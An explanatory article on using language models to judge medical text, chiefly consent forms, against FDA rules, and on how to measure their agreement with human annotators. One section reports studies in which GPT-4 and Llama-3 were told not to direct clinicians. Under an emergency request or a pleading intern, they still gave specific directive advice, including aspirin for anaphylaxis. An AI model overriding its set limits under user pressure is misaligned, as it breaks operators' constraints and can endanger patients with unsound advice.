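# Language models as judges of regulatory compliance in generated medical text: agreement with human annotators and its limits

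## How a language model checks medical text against regulatory rules

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write medical text, including consent forms for clinical trials, answers to patients' questions, and advice to doctors. This text has to follow written rules. Checking every draft against every rule takes people a long time, so researchers have begun to show a second language model a rule and a text and ask it whether the text meets the rule. The second model is the *judge*, the model that wrote the text is the *generator*, and the judge's decision on one text and one rule is a *verdict*.

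Suppose a hospital wants to test a new cancer tablet. The protocol, which is the plan for the trial, lists nausea as a common side effect and liver damage as a rare but serious one. It also schedules a liver biopsy in week 12. A generator uses the protocol to draft the consent form, which tells people what the trial involves before they agree to join. US rules require the form to state the reasonably foreseeable risks, and the judge checks whether the draft does so.

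### The rules

The requirement comes from section 50.25 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The section, which the government publishes online in the eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, lists eight basic elements of information that every participant must receive. One is "a description of any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts to the subject". The others include the purpose of the research and the participant's right to leave at any time.

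That line leaves a lot open, but *Informed Consent* (2023), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, clarifies part of it. Under the guidance, a form need not list every possible risk, especially if a long list would overwhelm the reader. It should describe the likely risks and the serious ones, without understating how probable or grave they are. It should also describe the risks and discomforts of tests, such as claustrophobia in an MRI scanner. So the cancer trial's form should mention liver damage, even though it is rare, and the risks and discomforts of the biopsy.

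In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, while the binding requirements are in the statutes and regulations the guidance cites. A *rule set*, the list of separately checkable requirements that a judge works through, can easily mix the two if its builders draw on guidance. A verdict of "violated" on a recommendation does not by itself show a breach of the law.

Some rules restrict what a text may contain. US doctors may prescribe a drug for a use the FDA has not approved ("off-label" use), but companies may not market it for that use (Lopez-Martinez, 2024, *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*). Similarly, the FDA's consent guidance allows a form to give facts about an unapproved use that is part of standard care, but not in a promotional way. A judge therefore has to decide whether a mention of the use informs or promotes, which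 seems harder than spotting a missing statement.

Another body of rules decides when software that advises clinicians counts as a medical device and so falls under FDA oversight. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four statutory criteria, and software escapes device status under them only if it meets all four:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
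- It works from medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily discuss, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently.

The FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions fails the last criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that advises patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. These classifications depend on what the maker intends the software to do. A judge is given only one output at a time, so its verdict can show at most that an answer looks like the output of a device.

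The FDA also reinterprets the criteria. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the main change from the 2022 version is that the FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA issued that revision on January 6, 2026 and replaced it on January 29, so rule sets and the verdicts based on them need dates.

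Other countries set their own limits on chatbots. Japan's *Medical Practitioners' Act* (1948, English text from Japanese Law Translation) sets out who may hold a medical licence, and a chatbot that diagnoses a patient does not have one. *IMNTPU at NTCIR-18 MedNLP-CHAT Task*, an entry in a research competition with a Japanese and a German part, shows one way to present national limits to a language model acting as a judge. The prompt describes medical, ethical and legal risk in words, then asks for a 1 or a 0 on each, with an explanation. A single label for "legal risk" is much coarser than the US consent elements, since a 1 does not identify which provision the chatbot's answer violates.

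### From regulation to verdict

The first step is to split the regulation into requirements that a reader can check one at a time. The first element of section 50.25 requires, in a single sentence, a statement that the study involves research, its purposes, its expected duration, a description of the procedures and identification of any experimental ones. A consent form can meet four of these requirements and miss the fifth, and a single verdict on the whole sentence would not show which one it missed. *InformGen* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that drafts consent forms, uses 18 rules derived from the FDA's guidance. The rules must also state when each one applies. The regulation requires an explanation of compensation for injury only when the research involves more than minimal risk, so a form for a minimal-risk study should not fail for leaving it out.

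Whoever builds the rule set then assigns each rule to the section of the form it governs. The judge checks the duration section for the length of the trial and the risks section for side effects. This keeps prompts short, but a form that explains the dangers of a biopsy under "Procedures" could fail the rule on risks, even though a participant would have read about them.

The prompt contains the rule's name, its description and the text of the section. For the cancer trial it might look like this (the example is made up):

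```
Rule: Foreseeable risks and discomforts
Description: The section describes the reasonably foreseeable risks
or discomforts of the study drug and of the study's procedures.
Text: "You will take one tablet a day and have a liver biopsy in
week 12. The tablets may cause nausea and tiredness."
Decide whether the text meets the rule. Answer "met" or "violated"
and give your reason in one sentence.
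```

A judge might return:

```
Verdict: violated
Reason: The text mentions a liver biopsy but describes no risk or
discomfort of the procedure.
```

The reason a judge gives for its verdict lets a human reviewer compare the verdict with the text in a few seconds, but it is weaker evidence of how the judge reached it. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), a paper on liability for AI errors in clinical care, argues that a model's after-the-fact explanation is another output, not its actual reasoning. The paper is about clinical advice, but the argument applies equally to a judge.

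The judge in this example could not detect a more serious omission, the risk of liver damage, because the prompt does not include the trial protocol. It flagged the missing biopsy risks because the draft mentions a biopsy. If the draft had mentioned pain and bleeding after the biopsy, the verdict would probably have been "met", even though the trial's most serious risk was still missing. Adding the protocol to the prompt would help, but protocols often run to more than fifty pages, and the judge would then have to find the relevant risks as well as apply the rule.

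Running the prompt for every rule and every form gives a table of verdicts, and the usual summary of that table is the *compliance rate*:

compliance rate = checks that come out as "met" ÷ all applicable checks

If 18 rules apply to a form and the judge finds one violated, the compliance rate is 17/18, or about 94%. Every rule has the same weight, so a form that omits only the length of the trial scores the same as one that omits only its risks. The regulation doesn't average across rules, so a form that scores 94% still lacks something a participant should have received. In studies that also allow a verdict of "partly met", researchers must decide how to count it.

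### Compliance, word overlap and accuracy

Older automatic scores for generated text can't check whether it follows regulatory rules. BLEU, developed for machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference. If the reference sentence is "The tablets may cause serious liver damage," then "The tablets may not cause serious liver damage" shares nearly every word with it but means the opposite. "This medicine can badly harm your liver" shares only one word but would help the participant more. Wang and colleagues note that such scores mainly measure overlap and miss the qualities that matter in a consent form. The reference form may also break the rules, so a high score may mean that the generated form breaks them too.

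Section 50.25 prescribes the exact wording of only one statement, a notice about the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, so a plain text search can check for it. Some researchers want to go further and compute verdicts in code wherever a rule allows it.

A compliance check also differs from a check of facts. If the draft gives the length of participation as six months but the protocol gives eighteen, the draft misinforms readers but still meets the rule that a form must state the expected duration. Wang and colleagues therefore score accuracy separately. They extract up to five key facts per section from the human-written form for the same trial and test whether the draft has each one right. Because their compliance check doesn't compare the draft with a human-written form, it works on new trials but misses errors like this one.

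Good writing doesn't guarantee compliance, since a fluent and friendly form can leave out a risk. But the regulations also require language that the participant can understand, so readability is partly a legal requirement. It is much harder to turn into a yes-or-no rule than a requirement to state the duration.

### Why instructing the generator is not enough

A cheaper alternative is to put the rules in the generator's own instructions and skip the judge. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested how well this works. The published version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), added a second, longer prompt.

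The study used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024. Each conversation opened with an instruction that cast the model as a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation, which could support a health professional but not replace or direct their judgement. The instruction gave a specific directive, especially in a time-critical illness, as an example of failure. The researchers then asked for preventive-care advice, followed by help in an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose, depending on the clinical setting), and finally sent a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five settings five times, giving 25 responses per model for each request. The longer prompt contained 48 examples of device and non-device functions, copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

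The table gives the share of final responses that contained device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment.

| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, 48 examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The 48 examples made no difference to the overall rate in emergencies. After the intern's plea, Llama-3 gave device-like advice about twice as often with the examples as without them (19 responses against 9). There were too few responses to give the exact percentages much weight, but the results don't suggest that a longer statement of the rules would have solved the problem. The zeros in the first row leave out four preventive-care responses in which Llama-3, given the short prompt, displayed device-like advice and then replaced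 it with a refusal. A check of the final text alone would miss advice the user had briefly seen.

Advice that broke the rule could still be sound. Weissman and colleagues rated all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, and many were what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an overdose. That rating looks generous, because their own list of responses shows Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and for opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. Weissman and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the models on a task outside the makers' stated purpose and against non-binding guidance.

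Both models are more than two years old and several generations behind, so the percentages don't show how current systems perform. The regulatory analysis is less dated. The FDA's new leniency towards single recommendations would not change the result for the emergency answers, because time-critical software still fails the fourth criterion. The dispute also continues. Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, is an unregulated medical device and that the FDA should intervene.

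### What it means to validate a judge

Weissman and colleagues scored all 300 responses by hand. A company whose chatbot answers patients all day can't do that, so it has a practical reason to use a language model as a judge. But the judge's verdicts also need to be checked, because it relies on written instructions, as did the language models that failed in the emergency scenarios.

The standard way to check the model's verdicts is to have people, called *annotators*, label a sample of the texts against the same rules, ideally without seeing the verdicts. The annotators may be clinicians, lawyers, regulatory specialists or none of these. Researchers use their labels as the reference and count how often the model's verdicts match them.

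Lopez-Martinez tested an automatic detector of off-label promotion against human annotators. The detector picks out drug and disease names, looks up the approved uses in an FDA database, and uses a small language model to judge whether the answer amounts to a recommendation. It flagged 15.4% of the responses that Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, gave to 14,300 synthetic customer questions. Human annotators, whose profession the paper does not give, then labelled a random sample of 2,000 responses. They agreed with about 86% of the detector's flags, and the detector had flagged about 80% of the responses they considered off-label promotion. A simple count of matching labels could easily have hidden the violations it missed, because most of the responses contained none.

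## How agreement between judge and annotators is measured

A made-up example shows how missed violations affect the common measures of agreement when most checks find that the rule was met. Annotators and a judge each make the same 1,000 rule checks. The annotators find 50 violations. The judge flags 30 of these, along with 19 of the 950 checks that the annotators consider compliant.

### The confusion matrix

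A *confusion matrix* counts how often each human label coincides with each verdict:

| | Judge: met | Judge: violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: met | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Annotators: violated | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 951 | 49 | 1,000 |

The basic measures all come from these four counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of checks where label and verdict match | (931 + 30) ÷ 1,000 | 96.1% |
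| Violation recall | Share of violations the judge flags | 30 ÷ 50 | 60% |
| Compliance recall | Share of compliant checks the judge passes | 931 ÷ 950 | 98% |
| Precision of flags | Share of flags that are real violations | 30 ÷ 49 | 61% |

An agreement of 96.1% is only slightly better than the 95% a judge would reach by answering "met" every time, and that judge's violation recall would be zero. Violation recall matters most for a trial participant, because a missed violation stays in the consent form. Precision matters more to the reviewer, who here has to read 49 flags to find 30 violations. Of the two figures for Lopez-Martinez's off-label detector, 86% was the precision of its flags and 80% was its violation recall.

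*F1* combines precision and recall in one number, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.61 for violations and 0.98 for the compliant class. *Macro F1* is the unweighted mean of the two, 0.79, so the 50 violations count as much as the 950 compliant checks. A judge that always answers "met" would get a macro F1 of 0.49.

Papers usually name the two recalls after a "positive" class, but they differ on which class that is. If a violation is positive, violation recall is the sensitivity, or true positive rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls a correct answer positive, which makes violation recall the specificity, or true negative rate. Wang and colleagues report both rates for their consent-form judge without defining "positive". They call the judge stricter than the annotators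 on two sections where its true negative rate was lower than its true positive rate. That is right if "positive" means "violated", but if it means "met", the same numbers show that the judge lets violations through. Liao and Chen, in *AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, advise researchers to report the full two-by-two table, which would remove the ambiguity.

### Why the compliance rate can mislead

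The judge in the example reports a compliance rate of 95.1% (951 of 1,000). The true rate, according to the annotators, is 95.0%. The two rates nearly match even though the judge misses 40% of the violations, because the 20 missed violations and the 19 false alarms almost cancel out.

They cancel only for a generator of about this quality. Suppose the judge keeps its two recalls but checks text from other generators. Its compliance rate is then

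judge's rate = compliance recall × true rate + (1 − violation recall) × (1 − true rate)

A generator with a true rate of 70% gets an inflated score of 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 80.6%, while one with a true rate of 99% gets a slightly low 97.4%. The real gap of 29 percentage points shrinks to 16.8, which is 29 multiplied by 0.58. This factor, called Youden's J, is the sum of the two recalls minus 1. By the formula in Lee and colleagues, this judge's rate is right only when the true rate is 0.40 ÷ 0.42, about 95.2%.

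If the two recalls are known, the error can be reversed. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and it has long served for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the short derivation for language-model judges, which solves the equation above for the true rate:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + violation recall − 1) ÷ (violation recall + compliance recall − 1)

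For the weak generator, the corrected rate is (0.806 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.406 ÷ 0.58 = 0.70, which is the true rate. Because the correction adjusts only the overall rate and doesn't identify which violations the judge missed, it is useful for comparing generators but not for approving a particular consent form.

A simpler correction takes the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled sample and adds it to the judge's rate. In the example that difference is −0.1 points, so the weak generator's 80.6% would become 80.5%, which is hardly an improvement. Lee and colleagues show that this correction goes wrong when the labelled sample and the new texts have different true rates. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works then, provided the recalls stay the same.

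That condition is hard to meet, because one generator may leave out whole statements while another words them too vaguely, and the vague ones are probably harder to catch. Suppose a new generator's true compliance rate is 70% and the judge catches only 40% of its violations. Its raw compliance rate is then 86.6%, and a correction that assumes the old recall of 60% gives 80%. A rival generator with a true rate of 75% and the old kind of violation would get a corrected rate of 75%, so the worse generator would rank higher.

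Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. When Gemma 4 31B judged the biology answers, Youden's J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, a correction that used the same recalls for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

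Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each generator before sharing a correction between them. A low J is a problem even for a single generator, because the correction divides by J, which magnifies any error in the estimated rates. When J is zero, the judge flags compliant text at the same rate as violating text, so its verdicts cannot be used to recover the true violation rate.

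### Cohen's kappa and prevalence

*Cohen's kappa* starts from raw agreement and subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the annotators answer "met" on 95.0% of checks and the judge on 95.1%. By chance, they would both answer "met" on 0.950 × 0.951 = 90.3% of checks and both answer "violated" on 0.050 × 0.049 = 0.2%. Chance agreement is therefore about 90.6%, and kappa is (0.961 − 0.906) ÷ (1 − 0.906), or about 0.59. A judge that always answers "met" gets a kappa of 0, so kappa is a much better guide than raw agreement when violations are rare.

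Kappa does, however, depend on *prevalence*, the share of checks that are violations. Here is the same judge, with the same recalls of 60% and 98%, on the three generators:

| True compliance rate | Judge's compliance rate | Raw agreement | Precision of flags | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.6% | 86.6% | 93% | 0.65 |
| 95% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 61% | 0.59 |
| 99% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 23% | 0.33 |

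As violations become rarer, raw agreement rises while kappa and precision fall. Many papers describe kappa in words using Landis and Koch's scale. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, calls a kappa of 0.71 "substantial". On that scale, this judge's agreement would be "substantial", "moderate" or "fair", depending on whose text it was checking.

Raw agreement can also differ widely when kappa is the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites one in which judge and experts agreed on 80% of items, with a kappa of 0.59. The earlier example has the same kappa but 96.1% agreement. Neither kappa nor raw agreement measures violation recall.

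Researchers can also too easily blame a low kappa on prevalence. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) studied how watermarks affect medical answers. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a model's choice of words that makes its text traceable. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers, flagging several kinds of error. To validate it, a board-certified physician labelled 500 single answers and 150 pairs of answers without knowing which model or watermark had produced them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same samples. The table gives the kappas for the single answers.

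| Error | Gemini and physician | Gemini and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Confident reasoning from a false premise | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Invented medical entity | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Broken language, such as a stray foreign word | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Corrupted spelling | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Wrong format or cut-off answer | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Invented patient details | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Misread detail from the question | 0.44 | 0.48 |
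| Real medical term misapplied | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Rieff and colleagues write that the low kappas are concentrated on rare flags for style (format, language and spelling) and attribute them to kappa's sensitivity to prevalence. Their results only partly support this. Gemini and Claude agree poorly on those three flags, with kappas of 0.39 to 0.50, but Gemini and the physician reach 0.66 to 0.73. All these kappas are based on the same 500 answers, so the rarity of an error can't by itself explain why Gemini agrees so much better with the physician than with Claude.

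The physician and Gemini agree least on misapplied terms, perhaps because it takes medical judgement to decide whether a real term is in the wrong place, whereas anyone can spot a stray Chinese word. Rarity is a less likely explanation. Averaged over the four combinations of model and watermark in the sample, Gemini found about 12 misapplied terms per 100 answers on the full benchmarks, and broken language in about 4% of answers. The two recalls for each flag would show whether Gemini missed errors the physician marked or flagged too many that the physician did not.

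Regulatory rule sets also mix easily spotted omissions with matters of judgement, and a single kappa across all the rules would blur that difference.

### Alternatives to kappa

*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, chance agreement is 2 × s × (1 − s), where s is the share of items labelled as violations, averaged over the two raters. In the example, s is 4.95%, so chance agreement is only 9.4% and AC1 is 0.96. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports AC1 beside kappa because kappa drops when one label dominates.

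AC1 avoids that drop but has a worse problem for compliance checks: a high AC1 is no evidence that a judge catches violations. The judge that always answers "met" gets an AC1 of 0.95. Across the three generators in the example, AC1 rises from 0.79 to 0.96 to 0.98 as violations become rarer, much as raw agreement does.

When a verdict can also be "partly met", plain kappa treats a confusion of "met" with "partly met" as just as bad as a confusion of "met" with "violated". *Weighted kappa* gives larger disagreements more weight:

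weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

On a three-point scale, a one-point disagreement counts half as much as a two-point disagreement with linear weights, and a quarter as much with quadratic weights. *Gwet's AC2* applies the same kind of weights to AC1.

Weighting can greatly change the measured agreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge scored answers on a five-level scale and matched the experts' combined score exactly on 66.7% of items. Its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.84, because only two of the 135 scores were more than one level off. That kappa seems a fair summary for a general quality score. In a compliance check, though, the one-level difference between "met" and "partly met" may decide whether a consent form goes back for correction, and quadratic weights penalize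 such errors only lightly. Researchers can make these errors visible by also reporting the recalls after merging "partly met" with one of the other grades, as long as they state which grade.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is for studies with more than two raters, or in which some raters skipped some items. It compares disagreement rather than agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

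Krippendorff's alpha also works for graded and numerical scores, given a suitable definition of disagreement. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which tests a method for refining scientific hypotheses, uses alpha to compare two human annotators and a judge, partly because it extends naturally to more than two raters. With two raters and two labels, alpha is nearly the same as kappa. In the example it is 0.59, and it depends on prevalence as kappa does.

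For numerical scores, such as a rating from 1 to 10 for how clearly a form explains its risks, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts:

ICC = variation between texts ÷ (variation between texts + variation between raters + random error)

This "absolute agreement" version of the ICC is stricter than an ordinary correlation. If a judge scored every form two points higher than the annotators did, the correlation would be 1, but the ICC would be lower. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, a judge and clinicians scored reports on 10-point scales. For clinical coherence, the ICC was 0.77 and the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76; the two measures are usually close.

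An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater or of several raters' average score, and it is higher for the average. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, but the ICC for their combined score was 0.996. The standard formula for averaging nine such raters predicts about that increase, so the higher figure doesn't mean that any one annotator was more reliable. Liao and Chen report an ICC of 0.867 for seven physicians rating clinical summaries and 0.818 for the best judge, but they don't state whether either figure is for a single rater, which makes the gap hard to interpret.

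### Uncertainty when violations are few

Violation recall is the most important measure in the example, but also the least certain, because it is based on only 50 of the 1,000 checks. The judge caught 30 of those 50 violations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 72% using the Wilson method, a common choice for proportions. The judge may therefore catch fewer than half of all violations or nearly three quarters of them. Compliance recall is based on the other 950 checks and has an interval of 97% to 99%.

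Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 violations. At a prevalence of 5%, annotators would have to label about 7,400 checks to find that many. Researchers can reduce the labeling by adding texts that are likely to contain violations, such as early drafts or forms from weak generators. The recalls can remain valid because each is calculated within one class, but raw agreement, precision and kappa all change with the mix. The added violations also have to resemble those that occur in practice. Researchers shouldn't choose texts by the judge's verdicts, because if annotators label only what the judge flagged, the sample will exclude the violations it missed.

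This uncertainty also affects the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that combines the error in the judge's rate with the errors in both recalls. If the judge checks 1,000 items from the weak generator and the recalls come from the example, the interval runs from about 60% to 77%, and most of its width comes from the small sample of 50 violations. For this generator, a sample of 600 violations and 400 compliant checks would reduce the margin from about eight points either side to about five, with the same amount of labelling.

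Annotators could also skip the judge and label about 120 randomly chosen checks from the weak generator, which would give an interval as narrow as the one from the correction. The correction makes more sense when the judge is very accurate or when many generators can share the same labelled sample, though Fiedler warns about this sharing. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With the same number of human labels, none of the seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

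All these intervals assume that the checks are independent, and rule checks rarely are. With 18 rules per consent form, 1,000 checks come from only about 56 forms. If one form is badly organised, the judge may get several of its rules wrong at once. A rough formula shows the effect:

effective number of checks = checks ÷ (1 + (checks per form − 1) × correlation within a form)

With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 checks give about as much information as 370 independent ones. The usual way to account for this is a *clustered bootstrap*. A computer draws whole forms at random, with replacement, until it has as many forms as the original sample, and recalculates the measure. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Afrasyab used this method on a sample of 50 answers from 33 prompts, drawing prompts instead of answers.

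Published sample sizes often need the same scrutiny. The validation in *MedCaseAgent* uses 30 clinician assessments, but they cover only 10 cases, each reviewed three times. *EUDAIMONIA* counts 180 comparisons between a judge and annotators, but two people labelled each of the 90 items, so every verdict by the judge is counted twice.

Errors can also cluster by rule. If the judge misapplies the rule on experimental procedures, all 20 missed violations could be of that rule, and the overall recall of 60% would not describe any of the 18 rules well. Calculating recall separately for each rule would reveal this, but 50 violations across 18 rules average fewer than three per rule, too few for a reliable estimate.

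### Choosing a label when there are several annotators

When several people label the same check, researchers have to decide how to measure a judge's agreement with them. The most generous method counts a verdict as correct if it matches any one annotator's label. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine in which a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%.

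When a verdict counts as correct if it matches at least one annotator, and there are only two labels, the judge can't be wrong on a check where one annotator answers "met" and another "violated". If annotators split on 20% of checks, a coin toss would match at least one of them on 60%, which is all of the disputed checks and half of the rest. Adding annotators makes splits more common and raises the figure further. The disputed checks are also likely to be the difficult ones, where a judge most needs testing. If only one of three annotators notices a missing risk, a judge that overlooks it still gets full credit.

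A majority vote avoids this, but it can also raise measured agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher on average when models were compared with the majority label of three human coders instead of with each coder separately. This gain is more legitimate, since a vote removes some individual mistakes. But agreement between a judge and a majority isn't directly comparable to agreement between two people, because only the first benefits from the vote.

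Pooling opinions can also raise the judge's agreement score. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) tested whether a jury of ten language models could determine which key facts appeared in clinical summaries. Against the majority vote of seven physicians, the jury had a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1 to 29 points, so the result supports the claim that the jury was not much worse than one physician but doesn't establish that it was better.

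*Tiny Moves* uses a stricter rule, counting an error only if both annotators flag it independently. In a compliance check, this would leave mostly clear-cut violations, which would probably raise the judge's violation recall. It would also count some of the judge's correct flags as false positives, when the judge and one annotator noticed a violation that the other annotator missed.

The fairest way to compare a judge with human annotators is to score it against each annotator separately and score the annotators against each other in the same way. In *EUDAIMONIA*, which uses this method, the judge agreed with individual annotators on 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the kappa between annotators was within 0.05 of the judge's.

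## The case for letting the judge replace annotators on explicit rules

A consent form must state how long each participant will be in the trial. A reader can check this by comparing the form with the rule, without medical training or an opinion about whether that time is too long. If a language model can read the two texts as well as a person can, a human annotator adds little except cost and delay.

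The case for replacing annotators rests on two conditions. The rule has to be written down, so that the judge and the annotator apply the same words, and the evidence has to be in the text that the judge receives. The judge then only has to check whether a statement is present, which doesn't require knowledge of what a good consent form looks like or how dangerous a biopsy is.

A language model can also check far more text than human annotators can. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, a language model checked 21,041 published trial reports against CONSORT, a checklist of what such reports should contain, making 886,788 checks, or about 42 per report. At one minute per check, a person would need more than seven years of full-time work. CONSORT is a publishing standard, not a law, but the task has the same form as a compliance check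 because both involve deciding whether a text meets a written requirement.

The model that did this work had a macro F1 of 0.86 and gave identical results in three repeated runs. Another model reached 0.89, with an accuracy of 84%. These scores don't show how often the models noticed a missing item. With two labels, the mean of the two classes' F1 scores cannot exceed the accuracy, so the second model's 0.89 must be a different kind of average, perhaps over the checklist items.

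### InformGen and its judge

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to FDA rules. To build a test set, InformBench, they searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, for trials with both a protocol and a consent form online. They kept 900, mostly cancer trials, because those had consent forms that were better formatted and followed the regulations more closely.

Two systems then drafted four sections of a consent form from each protocol. Both searched the protocol for relevant passages and passed them to a language model, either GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The baseline system added general guidance on writing the section. InformGen added the regulatory requirements, the instructions from a consent template, and two tables it extracted from the protocol. One table listed the scheduled visits and tests, and the other the risks of each procedure.

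GPT-4o judged the drafts, half of which it had also written. Applying 18 rules to 900 trials and four combinations of system and model required up to 64,800 verdicts. GPT-4o rated InformGen's drafts close to 100% compliant in most cases, whichever model had written them. The baseline did well only on the two sections with the simplest rules. Annotators also labelled the drafts for 100 of the trials, and the last column compares GPT-4o's verdicts with their labels.

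| Section of the form | Rules | Baseline's compliance rate | Judge compared with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of research | 2 | Requirements met | True negative rate noticeably below true positive rate |
| Duration of involvement | 2 | Requirements met | True negative rate noticeably below true positive rate |
| Procedures | 5 | 82–90% | True positive rate above 80%, true negative rate above 85% |
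| Risks and discomforts | 9 | 73–75% | True positive rate above 80%, true negative rate above 85% |

In the Procedures section, the baseline's drafts often didn't identify which procedures were experimental. The failures in the Risks section were more varied. Some drafts left out the possible loss of privacy or a foreseeable discomfort, and others failed to cover the risks without overwhelming the reader.

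Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable compliance judge and propose running it on every new draft. They describe the human annotators as experts in the discussion, but the 2025 preprint doesn't give the annotators' profession or report how often they agreed with one another. A journal version, *Compliance and factuality of large language models for clinical research document generation*, followed in 2026.

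The researchers found that the facts needed much more human work. On the same 100 trials, InformGen got 75% of the key facts in the Procedures section right, and the baseline got 30%. So a draft could pass nearly every rule while a quarter of its key facts were wrong or missing. In a test on 20 trials, people corrected the two extracted tables before drafting began, and InformGen's accuracy rose to between 80% and 95%. This suggests that the model could check the rules while people work on the facts, a division of labour that supporters of the judge might welcome.

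### Was the judge strict or lenient?

The conclusion that the judge is reliable depends partly on the Purpose and Duration sections, where Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4o as stricter than the annotators. That description is correct only if "positive" means "violated".

The compliance rates suggest that "positive" means "met". On the 100 trials that the annotators labelled, both they and the judge rated InformGen's Purpose and Duration sections as nearly perfect. A judge that often flagged compliant text could not have rated them so highly unless almost all of its false alarms fell on the baseline's drafts. It is simpler to suppose that the judge passed some of the few violations the annotators found, which would make it more lenient than they were.

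Those few violations are also a weak basis for estimating violation recall. Two rules applied to 100 drafts make 200 checks, and if 98% are compliant, only four are violations. A judge that caught three of the four would have a recall of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 95%. The near-perfect sections can therefore show that a judge rarely raises false alarms, but not that it would notice a missing statement.

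The Procedures and Risks sections are more informative because the baseline broke many of their rules. In these sections, recall exceeds 80% for both violations and compliant cases. This is respectable for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now several generations old, but the judge could still miss nearly one violation in five.

These recalls, however, are hard to reconcile with InformGen's score. A flawless draft gets a compliance rate equal to the judge's compliance recall, since the only possible errors are false alarms. If that recall is only a little above 80% or 85%, a flawless Risks section would score about the same, but InformGen scored close to 100%. Either the judge passed InformGen's text more readily than the baseline's, or the verdicts over all 900 trials were more lenient than those in the comparison with the annotators. The first is possible because InformGen drafts text to follow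 the same rules that the judge applies.

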